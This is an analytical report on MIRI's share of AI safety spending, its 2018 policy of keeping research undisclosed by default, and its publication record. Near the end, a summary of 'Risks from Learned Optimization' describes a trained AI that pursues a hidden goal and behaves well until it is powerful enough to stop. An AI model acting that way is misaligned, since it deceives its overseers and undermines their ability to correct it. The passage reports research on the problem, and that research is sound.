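The $40 million average is a worse match for MIRI's expenses in 2019, which were far higher than in the two years before. MIRI spent an average of $3.94 million a year from 2017 to 2019, about 10% of $40 million. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because both figures cover the same years.

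The OpenAI grant, by contrast, lowers MIRI's share. It falls within the three years that 80,000 Hours averaged, so it probably accounts for $10 million of the $40 million. Leaving it out would raise MIRI's 2019 share to 20%. Farquhar's method would have counted only OpenAI's safety work, which might have come to more than $450,000 by 2019 but was probably well short of $10 million.

80,000 Hours also excluded donors who did not explicitly give as part of effective altruism, and it did not try to count what companies spent from their own funds. Its total would therefore omit spending on DeepMind's safety team, which belonged to Google. If company teams spent another $10 million in 2019, enough for 33 researchers at $300,000 each, the field's total would be $50 million and MIRI's share would be 12%. If they spent $20 million, MIRI's share would be 10%.

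The $40 million may not include all of MIRI's budget, because MIRI had cryptocurrency donors who may not have considered themselves effective altruists, and it funded part of its 2019 spending from reserves. The 15% figure is the ratio of MIRI's spending to the giving of a particular group of donors. It is a reasonable approximation of MIRI's share of the field, but the adjustments above suggest that anything from 10% to 20% would be defensible.

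### MIRI among groups outside the companies

The groups' own reported spending gives a very different impression. A yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, written for donors choosing between them, lists the following amounts for MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Ought.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $3.75M | $6.0M |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1.45M | $2.0M |
| Ought | $0.5M | $1.0M |
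| Total | $5.7M | $9.0M |
| MIRI's share | 66% | 67% |

MIRI accounted for about two thirds of the total in both 2018 and 2019. Using its tax returns instead of its own rounded figures gives a share of 65% in 2018 and 67% in 2019. The share stayed steady because the other two groups were growing as well. MIRI's spending rose by 60%, while Ought's doubled and the Berkeley centre's rose by more than a third.

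These figures are better than the $40 million in some ways, because they cover actual spending in single years and all three groups mainly did technical research. But they exclude DeepMind and OpenAI, the groups most likely to have spent amounts comparable to MIRI's. They also exclude FHI, which did some technical work.

MIRI's share falls to 56% when three more non-profits are included. The same comparison lists 2019 spending of $250,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, about $316,000 for AI Impacts, and $1.1 million for the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent of a research institute that studied how advanced AI might cause extreme suffering. Much of these groups' work was on strategy or on risks other than AI, so whether to include them depends on what is being measured.

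### Why 15% and 67% are both right

The two percentages have the same numerator, to within rounding, and different denominators. MIRI, the Berkeley centre and Ought spent $9 million between them in 2019. That is 22.5% of $40 million, and MIRI accounted for 67% of that 22.5%:

0.67 × 0.225 ≈ 0.15.

The remaining $31 million probably includes the yearly instalment for OpenAI, which was larger than the three groups' combined budgets. It also includes grants to universities, some of which would not have been spent until later. Open Philanthropy had also begun funding doctoral students in AI, some of whom would move into safety research only after they graduated, if at all.

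The 67% figure is a better guide to the technical research that donors could support outside the big companies. It is MIRI's share of the combined budgets of MIRI, the Berkeley centre and Ought. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results, outsiders lost access to much of the work in this part of the field.

15% is a much closer estimate of MIRI's share of all AI safety spending than 67%. The 67% figure is a share of a total that excludes the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, which did much of the best-known experimental work. Using it to support the complaint that early AI safety neglected machine learning would be misleading, because that complaint is usually about the whole field.

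MIRI's share of the research done in 2019 was probably higher than 15%, because some of the $40 million was for general support, training or future work. The 15% figure therefore also doesn't show that MIRI was a minor research group that year. It is hard to say how much higher its share of research was, since company spending, which the $40 million leaves out, would have to be added.

### All six years together

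Nobody seems to have published MIRI's share for 2014 to 2019 as a whole, so this report calculates it, assuming that the field spent $20 million in 2018. That is roughly what the field would have spent if its spending had grown by the same factor in 2018 and 2019, almost doubling each year from $10.5 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019. The September 2018 tally of researchers happens to give a similar amount.

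| Year | MIRI's expenses | Field total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | $6.5M | $22.1M | 29% |
| 2018 | $3.7M | $20M (assumed) | 18% |
| 2019 | $6.1M | $40M | 15% |
| All six years | $16.2M | $82.1M | 20% |

On these figures, MIRI's spending was about a fifth of the field's total. The last two years make up almost three quarters of that total, so the result depends mostly on the assumption for 2018 and the rough estimate for 2019, and only a little on Farquhar's much more careful work on the earlier years.

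The total for 2018 could be too high or too low. Farquhar had worried about a "funding cliff" that year, because the grants supporting FHI and many of the Future of Life Institute's recipients were due to end. If the total had stayed at $10.5 million in 2018, MIRI's pooled share would be 22%. If the total had risen by the same dollar amount in each of the two years, it would have been about $25 million in 2018, and the pooled share would be 19%.

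A change to the 2019 total affects MIRI's pooled share more. Removing the OpenAI grant would cut that total to $30 million and the interpolated 2018 total to about $18 million, making MIRI's pooled share 23%. Adding $20 million of company spending in 2019 would raise the totals to $60 million and $25 million, making the pooled share 15%.

Adding the years together is also a problem because the two sources counted spending differently. Farquhar tried to measure spending in the year when people did the work, and included company teams. 80,000 Hours averaged donors' grants over three years, left out the companies' own money and put rationality training in a separate category. Part of the jump from $10.5 million to $40 million therefore comes from the change in method, but we can't tell how much without a proper count for at least one of the later years.

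The pooled figure of 20% also gives most weight to the years when the field was largest. If each year counts equally, MIRI's average share is 31%, because MIRI did about half of the spending in 2014 and 2015, when the field spent very little. The 20% is the better estimate of how much of the period's money went through MIRI. The 31% may be more useful for understanding what a newcomer to the field would have found in a typical year.

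## The 2018 decision to keep research undisclosed by default

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it had "recently" decided to make most of its research nondisclosed by default. The announcement was part of a long account of its new research directions, much of which is a recruiting pitch to software engineers. The account was published under the name of MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), who explained in a footnote that several staff members had put it together, and that the byline meant he endorsed it and had written a fair amount of it.

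Under this rule, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decides to release them. Soares expected that decision to usually depend on a specific safety benefit, so a result that was merely interesting and harmless would tend to stay internal.

Soares did not specify which research "most" covered. The clearest case was the new software-based programme, whose technical details MIRI did not plan to distribute "anytime soon", though it was still willing to discuss the programme's purpose and general themes. Agent foundations remained a major focus. MIRI continued to publish some of that work, but Soares did not promise that its results would stay public.

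Some of the work MIRI funded stayed public after the announcement, though one donor, who published a review of AI safety organisations every December, concluded that all of MIRI's programmes had become essentially secret. In late 2017, the donor had expected MIRI to do secret research mostly in addition to its existing programmes. In reply to the donor's 2019 review, a researcher funded by MIRI said that the policy did not directly affect them and that they made the vast majority of their work public. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, said their own work was public too.

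The rule applied to all results, including half-finished proofs, failed attempts and software experiments. We therefore can't infer whether a result was theoretical or empirical from the fact that MIRI kept it internal. We also can't infer a fraction of MIRI's budget from "most results", since a year of expensive engineering might produce one result and a month at a whiteboard might produce five.

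### Earlier secrecy at MIRI

The reviewer knew of at least one earlier case, from 2010, in which MIRI decided not to publish research for similar reasons. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI never released it and may even have forgotten it.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. According to one outside commenter, MIRI took almost six months to decide whether to release it. MIRI had done a similar check on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's early account of how to choose when others can predict one's choice. MIRI published both results after checking them, but under the 2018 rule a result could pass the same check and still stay internal.

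The new programme grew out of work that Benya Fallenstein had begun around 2015, and Yudkowsky and Soares contributed further ideas. In December 2017, MIRI asked donors to support its new directions. It wrote that it aimed to share new insights and techniques with leading AI developers, and it did not mention keeping the results private. But the appeal also described the kind of project that MIRI would trust to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Such a project would need strong operational security and "research closure", which presumably meant keeping its findings to itself.

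The policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier. Soares thought these had become more bearable since a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that helped bring AI risk to the attention of mainstream researchers. Outreach had mattered more to MIRI before the conference. By 2018 MIRI believed most research motivated by AGI safety was at least partly outreach, because many technical researchers chose problems with the stated goal of drawing others into the field. Soares also thought a lack of money limited MIRI less than it used to, though it still did somewhat, so MIRI could better tolerate making its work harder for donors to evaluate.

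### Deconfusion

Soares's case for the policy relies heavily on deconfusion, the kind of progress MIRI hoped to make. As an example, Soares recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides (naively, this gives 8 = 0). The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares no longer was, despite being a worse mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out coherent concepts of infinity that a student could learn. Such deconfusion is hard to achieve the first time but much easier to pass on.

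MIRI thought people's understanding of alignment was still at the earlier stage. A program that plays Go, for example, reasons only about a Go board, so it seems unlikely to take over the world even with enormous computing power. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. An ancient hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits was wrong about a lot but still reasoned about the world in a way that a chess program does not. Soares couldn't explain the difference precisely and suspected the question itself was confused.

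With this goal, MIRI could believe it was making progress while having few conventional results. Soares complained that no AI venue would take a paper whose main message was that its authors had become a little less confused, partly because the new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated. Salamon admitted that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane". Outsiders have trouble judging this kind of progress because researchers can feel less confused without being so. A published definition or proof gives other people something to check.

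### Haste and half-formed ideas

MIRI regarded AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. Soares expected researchers there to reach the most important insights sooner if they focused on research without feeling pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much. He thought most of MIRI's research at the time was, "at best", like the hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. Faraday was guided by intuitions he could not formalize, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the discoveries in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares had also often met people who had read some of MIRI's papers and still deeply misunderstood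 why MIRI was doing the research.

The analogy also supports publishing. By Soares's account, Maxwell got to the equations by reading Faraday's work, so he would have had much less to go on if Faraday had kept his notes private. MIRI was in effect betting that someone on its staff, or one of the few outsiders it shared research with, could do for its work what Maxwell did for Faraday's.

Some readers expected the policy to have drawbacks. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to Soares's announcement on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter there called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit an AI's impact, thought the policy might be beneficial but worried about spending the dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now, partly to find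 out whether they could do it. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them. This would have saved most of the time MIRI wanted to save, but someone would still have had to check the notes for danger.

### The risk of speeding up AI capabilities

MIRI also worried that alignment research could make AI systems more powerful before anyone knew how to control them. Soares explained this worry by comparing two mathematical discoveries, interval arithmetic and probability theory.

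Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round. On a machine that keeps four digits, the square root of 2 comes out as 1.414, with no indication of how large the error is. Interval arithmetic instead returns a lower and an upper bound, here 1.414 and 1.415, and the true value always lies between them. This takes more computation, and its only purpose is to ensure that errors are no larger than expected. Publishing interval arithmetic would give people a safer way to calculate without helping anyone build a faster computer.

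Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms. It can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. An eighteenth-century mathematician deciding whether to publish a theorem about dice could not have foreseen its use in machine learning.

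If insights about alignment are like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers adopt them. If they are like probability theory, publishing them might bring AGI closer without making it any safer. Soares found both cases plausible and thought it very hard to tell in advance which one an insight would resemble. MIRI therefore favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

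This shows that publication could do harm, but not how likely the harm is. Soares did not cite any MIRI result that had sped up AI development, and machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, despite MIRI's worry about it. The argument would also apply to much basic research on intelligence, and it is hard to tell when a result has become safe to release if its consequences may take ten years to appear. Soares did not present the argument as proof. His stated aim was to explain how MIRI's leadership was thinking, not to convince every rational reader to do the same.

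The argument is also somewhat at odds with MIRI's haste. MIRI has good reason to hurry if AGI is close, but a new basic insight then has little time to lead to more powerful AI. If AGI is far off, the insight has plenty of time to do so, but saving researchers a few months of writing matters less. Soares granted that the danger of advancing capabilities was less important if AGI was coming soon. MIRI's staff disagreed about when it would come, however, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if the shorter forecasts were right. That is a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the two reasons for the policy are unlikely to both be very strong.

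The fear of speeding up capabilities is mainly a reason to withhold theory and software based on it, and a much weaker reason to withhold ordinary machine learning experiments. Showing that a current neural network behaves badly in an unfamiliar setting seems less likely to reveal a new route to AGI than finding a new foundation for optimization, one of the aims of MIRI's private programme. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader called rk asked whether it would be consistent to guard fundamental insights about intelligence while working openly on ways to align systems built with existing methods, and nothing in Soares's argument rules this out.

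### Thinking in private

Soares believed that the prospect of publication also affected what researchers were willing to think about. Many at MIRI, including Soares, reported flinching away from an insight when they hadn't yet considered whether it might advance AI capabilities, and they usually hadn't, because doing so took a lot of effort. Soares feared that the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the ones they were looking for.

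MIRI had experimented with retreats and research rooms where everyone understood that ideas would not leave the group, except perhaps after a long and tedious approval process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and took their brainstorming further in these conditions. The new policy extended the arrangement to most of MIRI's research. Staff could now share an idea with colleagues immediately and wait to consider whether it was dangerous until someone wanted to publish it.

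In the discussion under Bensinger's post, David Manheim agreed that having to separate what one thinks about from what one can discuss has a real downside. He recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. His account makes the inhibition Soares described more believable, but the evidence that secrecy removed it consists of reports from MIRI's own researchers. They may well have felt freer without having better ideas, and Soares did not compare what the open and closed sessions produced.

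Soares also thought privacy might help people concentrate, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He pointed to scientists who had done early-stage work in isolation and to start-up founders who had found secrecy useful. Ben Pace found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of solitary work in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own ability. Pace thought the policy sensible for an institute that cared only about making research progress in the next few years, but very bad for outreach and building a field.

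### Leaving the decision for later

MIRI expected to become better at judging what to release. By waiting, it could decide later which findings to develop further and whether to share a result with the public, with another closed safety group, or only with groups whose security and motives it trusted. Once a result was published, MIRI could no longer limit who saw it.

Soares conceded that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the less time other people would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to waste effort discovering it independently. The 2010 case points to another risk, that an organisation will put off the decision and never return to it.

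### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed several ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
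- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would cause social and logistical difficulties.

MIRI planned to offset some of the policy's harm to recruiting, partly through its workshops for computer scientists. Soares was not very worried that the policy would slow down other researchers. MIRI expected to face most of the remaining drawbacks "in full", but still thought the policy would speed up its own research overall.

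The loss of feedback may have done the most harm to the quality of the research. Even the announcement drew a useful criticism on LessWrong, where John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common and that treating them together was causing unnecessary confusion. Soares had just named optimization as something MIRI was still confused about. Maxwell could have been wrong, but MIRI would get fewer such comments if fewer people read its work.

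Maxwell also gave a reason for having separate teams. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. It then runs all three versions and follows the majority when they disagree. Similarly, several AI safety groups working separately might catch flaws that one group would miss. But the method works only if someone eventually compares the results, and a group that never releases its work can't contribute to that comparison.

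Secrecy by default may also be a poor way to protect dangerous results. Another online critic argued that keeping too many secrets weakens the protection of the important ones, and that withholding research from release won't keep it secret without strict formal controls. This objection is weaker against MIRI's other reasons for the policy, since researchers can save time by not writing papers even if some of their ideas leak.

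### A donor's objection

The reviewer who had known of the 2010 case found the policy "very awkward to deal with". Donors who refuse to fund research they can't see give researchers a financial reason to reveal something dangerous, but funding it on trust may support charlatans, or sincere people who are getting nowhere.

The reviewer listed reasons other than dangerous findings that a group might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, its members might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and trying to hide it. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were intelligent and probably believed in their work, but added in 2019 that talented, isolated teams have often spent years on pointless projects.

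To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a productive research group with an ordinary publication policy has a 5% chance of publishing nothing in a given year, and an unproductive one has a 50% chance. A year of silence is then ten times as likely from the unproductive group, so it is strong evidence that a group is unproductive. If both groups adopt a rule like MIRI's, the chances might rise to 80% and 90%. Silence is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the unproductive group, and a donor learns almost nothing from it. The policy therefore makes failure harder to detect, but MIRI's silence is also not good evidence of failure.

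The reviewer considered some ways around this. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral principles they trusted completely, but the reviewer did not trust MIRI, or many other organisations, that much. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous findings secret, but counting on that would be risky.

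After donating to MIRI for many years, the reviewer gave it nothing in 2018, mainly because of its lack of disclosure but also because of its large budget and reserves. The reviewer acknowledged that MIRI had been generous with its time in trying to explain its work.

### Replies to the objection

When the reviewer repeated the objection in December 2019, a commenter who had long endorsed donating to MIRI replied that outsiders had checked the work little more when it was public. Most of academia and industry had shown no interest, the commenter said. A few people had engaged with it, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but he mostly couldn't see why the approach would succeed and was unlikely to prove that it would fail. The commenter had supported MIRI because they trusted its leaders' judgement, and had not relied on anyone else to check the research.

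This is a good reason to think that donors lost less than it might appear, but the risk of abuse remains. If hardly anyone had checked MIRI's earlier work, that is also a reason to be less sure about it. The few checks that did happen could still matter a great deal. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI's research and made a substantial donation because it liked the paper on logical induction. The first commenter agreed, remembered that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of the earlier work, and said that this was a reason for MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years. Trust in MIRI's leaders also doesn't much help donors who don't know them or can't judge their thinking.

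The same commenter argued that MIRI was unlikely to be using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because it had been cautious about publishing logical induction, which was clearly a result. This makes MIRI's stated motives more credible, but MIRI could have been sincere about secrecy and still had no comparable results to withhold after 2018. The commenter also cited Soares's report of having solved the original version of a 2014 agenda problem about agents that build successors they can trust. The solution was still unpublished, so a donor who accepted this evidence would again be relying on Soares's word.

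The researcher, who disclosed that MIRI had funded their work, thought it fair to judge a safety organisation only by its public output, but saw no reason to rule one out just because it also did private work. Donors make a similar mistake when they dismiss a charity for having high overheads, because it may still achieve more per dollar than one with lower overheads.

Giving no credit for undisclosed work deals with the risk of abuse, because donors don't have to trust anyone's claims about it. It is also close to the reviewer's own method of comparing each organisation's output for the year with its budget. But it doesn't solve the problem of incentives. If half of a group's budget goes to undisclosed research, its public research has to be twice as valuable per dollar spent on it to match that of a group that publishes everything. The first group could improve its rating by publishing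 more, including results it thought were dangerous.

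## What the publication record shows and misses

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database that can be used to compare MIRI's public output with that of other groups. It covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale, and was intended partly to help donors assess organisations by their research. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute later made a search tool for the database, called *AI Safety Papers*.

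### How the database counts papers

Riedel and Deibel tried to find everything that 17 organisations with some focus on AI safety had formally written up from 2016 to 2020, including preprints and white papers as well as journal articles. They found about 360 items. The organisations include MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ought, DeepMind and OpenAI. The database also has about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older papers and work from other institutions, but its coverage of these is patchy.

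Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was motivated by the problem of making transformative AI turn out well and had substantive content about that problem for other researchers. The work didn't have to mention such AI, because some researchers work in places where that would seem too strange. But they left out any paper that its authors would probably have written without this concern. They set a low bar for quality and did not require peer review.

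The rule about motivation is hard to apply to mainstream machine learning. One researcher in that field objected that the database omitted two papers on verification, which here means proving that a neural network will behave as specified, and credited one of them with helping to open up a productive line of academic work. The researcher suspected that if a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and attracted little academic interest, its papers would have qualified. One of the compilers replied that this was certainly possible, partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to advanced AI, making it much easier for a non-expert to see. The compiler preferred to resolve such inconsistencies by leaving out both kinds of paper.

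The rule therefore probably makes the field look somewhat more theoretical than it was, because empirical researchers often had other reasons for their work or didn't mention advanced AI. DeepMind is a partial exception. The same critic pointed out that the database included a fairly full set of DeepMind's papers on robustness but left out very similar work from elsewhere.

When several organisations contributed to a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally. An organisation counted as a contributor if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. A paper with one author from MIRI and four from a university group on the list would give each organisation half a paper.

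The database also doesn't separate theoretical from empirical work. It sorts papers into technical safety, which is about designing and understanding AI systems, and "meta" safety, which covers strategy, forecasting and governance. Agent foundations, logical uncertainty, robustness and verification all count as technical, so *Logical Induction* would fall into the same category as a set of experiments on neural networks. Anyone who wanted the balance between theory and experiment would have to re-sort the technical papers by method.

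### The drop in 2020

Riedel and Deibel counted 73 formal technical papers from the safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. MIRI's nondisclosure policy can explain very little of this drop of 23. MIRI's own list has three papers for 2019, so even if it had stopped publishing altogether, the count would have fallen by only three. Output also fell at the Berkeley centre, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, the four largest contributors of technical work.

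Technical papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32 over the same year, so the total fell only from 92 to 82. The total including blog posts and other web pages rose from 125 to 161. The compilers considered the pandemic, a move towards blogging and delays in finding recent papers as explanations for the fall in technical papers, but none of these explained why strategy and governance papers had not fallen too.

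The drop made them trust their data less, and they decided not to analyse how each organisation's output had changed over time. They also warned that MIRI's default was now not to publish its research. The only MIRI work they had for 2020 was some blog posts and a few preprints from several years earlier that had finally come out in journals.

### MIRI's own list

MIRI lists its publications by year on its website. The table shows the number of entries under each of those years, and the number by the date in each entry's citation, which is often the date of a later journal or book version. The last column is MIRI's expenses, from its tax returns, divided by the number of entries.

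| Year | Entries on MIRI's list | Entries by citation date | Expenses per listed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 15 | $56,000 |
| 2015 | 14 | 14 | $118,000 |
| 2016 | 12 | 11 | $147,000 |
| 2017 | 7 | 6 | $303,000 |
| 2018 | 2 | 5 | $1,830,000 |
| 2019 | 3 | 4 | $2,017,000 |

Most of the decline came before MIRI announced the policy near the end of 2018. The list had already shrunk from 17 entries to 7 by 2017. MIRI may have been holding results back informally before the announcement, since it began its new research directions around 2017, but that can't explain why the count was falling in 2015 and 2016.

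The early years are also an unusually high baseline. Of the 31 entries for 2014 and 2015, 19 were technical reports that MIRI issued itself. It issued two more in 2016 and none from 2017 to 2019. One long-time supporter recalled that MIRI had written "a ton of formal-looking papers" for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, in case a research field suddenly formed around them, and that hardly anyone read them or built on them. The dates on MIRI's *Revisions* page, which tracks later changes to its papers, are roughly consistent with this account. MIRI posted its research agenda on 23 December 2014 and at least two more technical reports the next month.

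The list is also an imprecise measure of staff output, because it includes papers by people at other institutions, such as Stuart Armstrong of FHI, and counts the full and abridged versions of *Logical Induction* separately.

### Misleading dates

Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, at a workshop in March 2017. They edited it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019, and the journal published it in 2020. Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by when they first appeared, but changed the date once a journal published the paper. That convention moves the paper from 2017, before the nondisclosure policy, to 2020, after it. A reader comparing the two periods would take the paper as a sign that MIRI was still releasing new work.

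Riedel and Deibel used this paper to illustrate the problem. They kept the convention because the alternative was to look up by hand when each preprint first appeared, and the result would have been non-standard. Under this convention, the count for a past year can fall as journals publish its preprints.

MIRI's apparent output after 2017 depends a good deal on how its papers are dated. Its list has five entries for 2018 and 2019 together, but nine entries have citations dated to those years. The other four are two older papers reprinted in a 2018 book, a 2017 preprint that its author later presented at a conference, and a paper by Andrew Critch that first appeared in 2016 and was published in a journal in 2019.

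Dating a paper by its first appearance can also mislead. "Embedded Agency" grew out of slides and blog posts from 2018, but MIRI lists it under 2019 because the paper went online that February.

### What MIRI published in 2018 and 2019

| Year listed | Title | Authors | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" | Armstrong, Mindermann | Impossibility argument |
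| 2018 | "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" | Manheim, Garrabrant | Classification of concepts |
| 2019 | "Embedded Agency" | Demski, Garrabrant | Conceptual overview |
| 2019 | "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" | Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Skalse, Garrabrant | Conceptual analysis |
| 2019 | "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" | Kosoy | Algorithm with a proof |

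All five papers are theoretical, in the sense that a sceptic would mainly need to check their arguments and proofs. But three deal with problems that arise in machine learning.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a machine that infers what people want from what they do. Someone on a diet who eats a slice of cake may want the cake more than the weight loss, or may want the weight loss more but have weak willpower. Any behaviour fits any set of preferences under some assumption about how the person is irrational. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

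The Goodhart paper is about why a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Scott Garrabrant had argued in an earlier blog post that this happens in several different ways, and the paper develops his classification.

"Embedded Agency" collects the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The agent can't hold a complete model of its environment because it is smaller than that environment. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. The donor who reviewed AI safety groups each December found the posts very intuitive, but thought they contained little new to someone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

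"Risks from Learned Optimization" starts from the fact that training is a search for a system that scores well on some objective. On a complex task, the best system the search finds may itself be an optimizer, which looks for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Pursuing that goal must produce good scores during training, or the search would have picked a different system, but the goal can still differ from the intended one. A system whose goal was influence, for example, might behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Evan Hubinger and colleagues therefore separated the problem of choosing a good training objective from that of ensuring that the trained system pursues it. They studied machine learning through conceptual argument, so sorting papers by subject could easily misclassify this one.

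Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI called a research associate, studied agents that learn by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are permanent. An agent that tries everything will eventually make one of these mistakes. In Kosoy's algorithm, a human occasionally helps the agent avoid them, and Kosoy proved a limit on how far the algorithm's performance falls short of the best possible. The proof does not cover an agent that tries to stop the human from helping. Kosoy presented the work in a safety workshop at a machine-learning conference.

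Little of the 2019 output was work that MIRI's regular staff began after the policy. "Embedded Agency" already existed as blog posts. In its November fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) listed "The Inner Alignment Problem" as a forthcoming paper with the same five authors as "Risks from Learned Optimization", so that project was well under way when the policy was announced. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also had co-authors from FHI and OpenAI.

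The 50 entries for 2014 to 2017 are similar in type. Judging by their titles, about eight are on forecasting, history, ethics or policy, and nearly all the others are theory. Two are fairly close to software. One describes Botworld, a simulated environment for studying agents that are part of their world, and the other is about HOL, a computer system for checking mathematical proofs. None of the titles suggests an experiment on a trained neural network. MIRI's published work was therefore almost entirely theoretical before and after 2018, even though it had begun to employ many more programmers.

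### Blog posts

Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their statistics because they had no systematic way to find them all. Their database had 358 web items, including 161 posts from three discussion forums, and they described the selection as "pretty random". Blog posts also lack the citation counts that help readers pick out the more notable papers.

This leaves out much of the field's public discussion. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, by Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Berkeley centre, links to more than 300 articles, mostly blog posts, chosen from around 500. The review omits some areas of machine learning and includes some work from 2018, so its total is not exactly comparable with the database's 92 technical papers for 2019. Still, formal papers were clearly a minority of what people in the field were reading.

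MIRI also relied on posts. In 2018 Yudkowsky published "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue set in a world where people try to reach the Moon before discovering calculus or Newtonian mechanics. He also published a long exchange with Paul Christiano about iterated amplification, and Abram Demski wrote an illustrated explanation of some results related to logical induction. The donor who wrote the yearly reviews discussed all of these and "Embedded Agency", but concluded that, apart from such exceptions, MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year.

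MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists four new alignment posts, one of them in two parts. MIRI lists fewer papers than that for all of 2018. Two of the posts compare rival theories of rational choice: causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it would be evidence for. The other two are about limiting the risks of a question-answering system and about keeping an AI open to correction.

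Adding posts to the count would make MIRI look more productive but would barely change the balance between theory and experiment, since these posts are also theoretical. The items counted would also vary even more in size, since MIRI described some of its recent public results on agent foundations as "relatively small".

### Why the missing work is not a random sample

If MIRI had withheld results at random, its papers would still fairly represent the kinds of work it did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it produced five theoretical and five software results in a year and published four of the ten. If it chose at random, it would on average publish two of each, the same even split as in the full set. But if it withheld all five software results and one theoretical result, all four published results would be theoretical.

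MIRI's policy was closer to the second case, since it applied most clearly to the new software-based programme. A count of its papers therefore understates MIRI's size and probably makes its work look more purely theoretical than it was.

The publication record makes MIRI look much smaller than its spending does. MIRI's three papers for 2019 are about 4% of the 73 that Riedel and Deibel counted from safety organisations, while its share of spending that year was around 15%. Dividing the credit for joint papers would lower the 4% further. In a count of the whole field's papers, having too few from MIRI makes the field look less theoretical than it is, while the absence of MIRI's software work makes it look more theoretical. These errors partly offset each other, but they may not cancel out.

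It is also unclear how much of the missing work was empirical. Soares described the new programme as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and thought people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to rule out certain errors. A paper from the programme might have been mostly theory, with a program to illustrate it. But one of the programme's themes was experimenting with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment, and those experiments would count as empirical.

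Some theory is missing too, including Soares's solution to the "tiling agents" problem, the agenda's problem about trustworthy successors. In November 2018 Soares wrote that a paper on it would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI's list, which runs to 2025, includes no such paper after that date.

### Other reasons for fewer papers

The tiling result also shows that MIRI could leave work unpublished without considering it dangerous, since Soares attributed the delay to spending little time writing papers. MIRI was encouraging its other researchers to treat explaining their work as "a secondary priority" and to worry less about appealing to a wide audience. Work that would once have become a technical report could stay in someone's notes or become a forum post.

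MIRI's most frequent authors also changed what they were working on, which probably mattered even more. Of the 50 entries for 2014 to 2017, 30 had at least one author among the new programme's three originators, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

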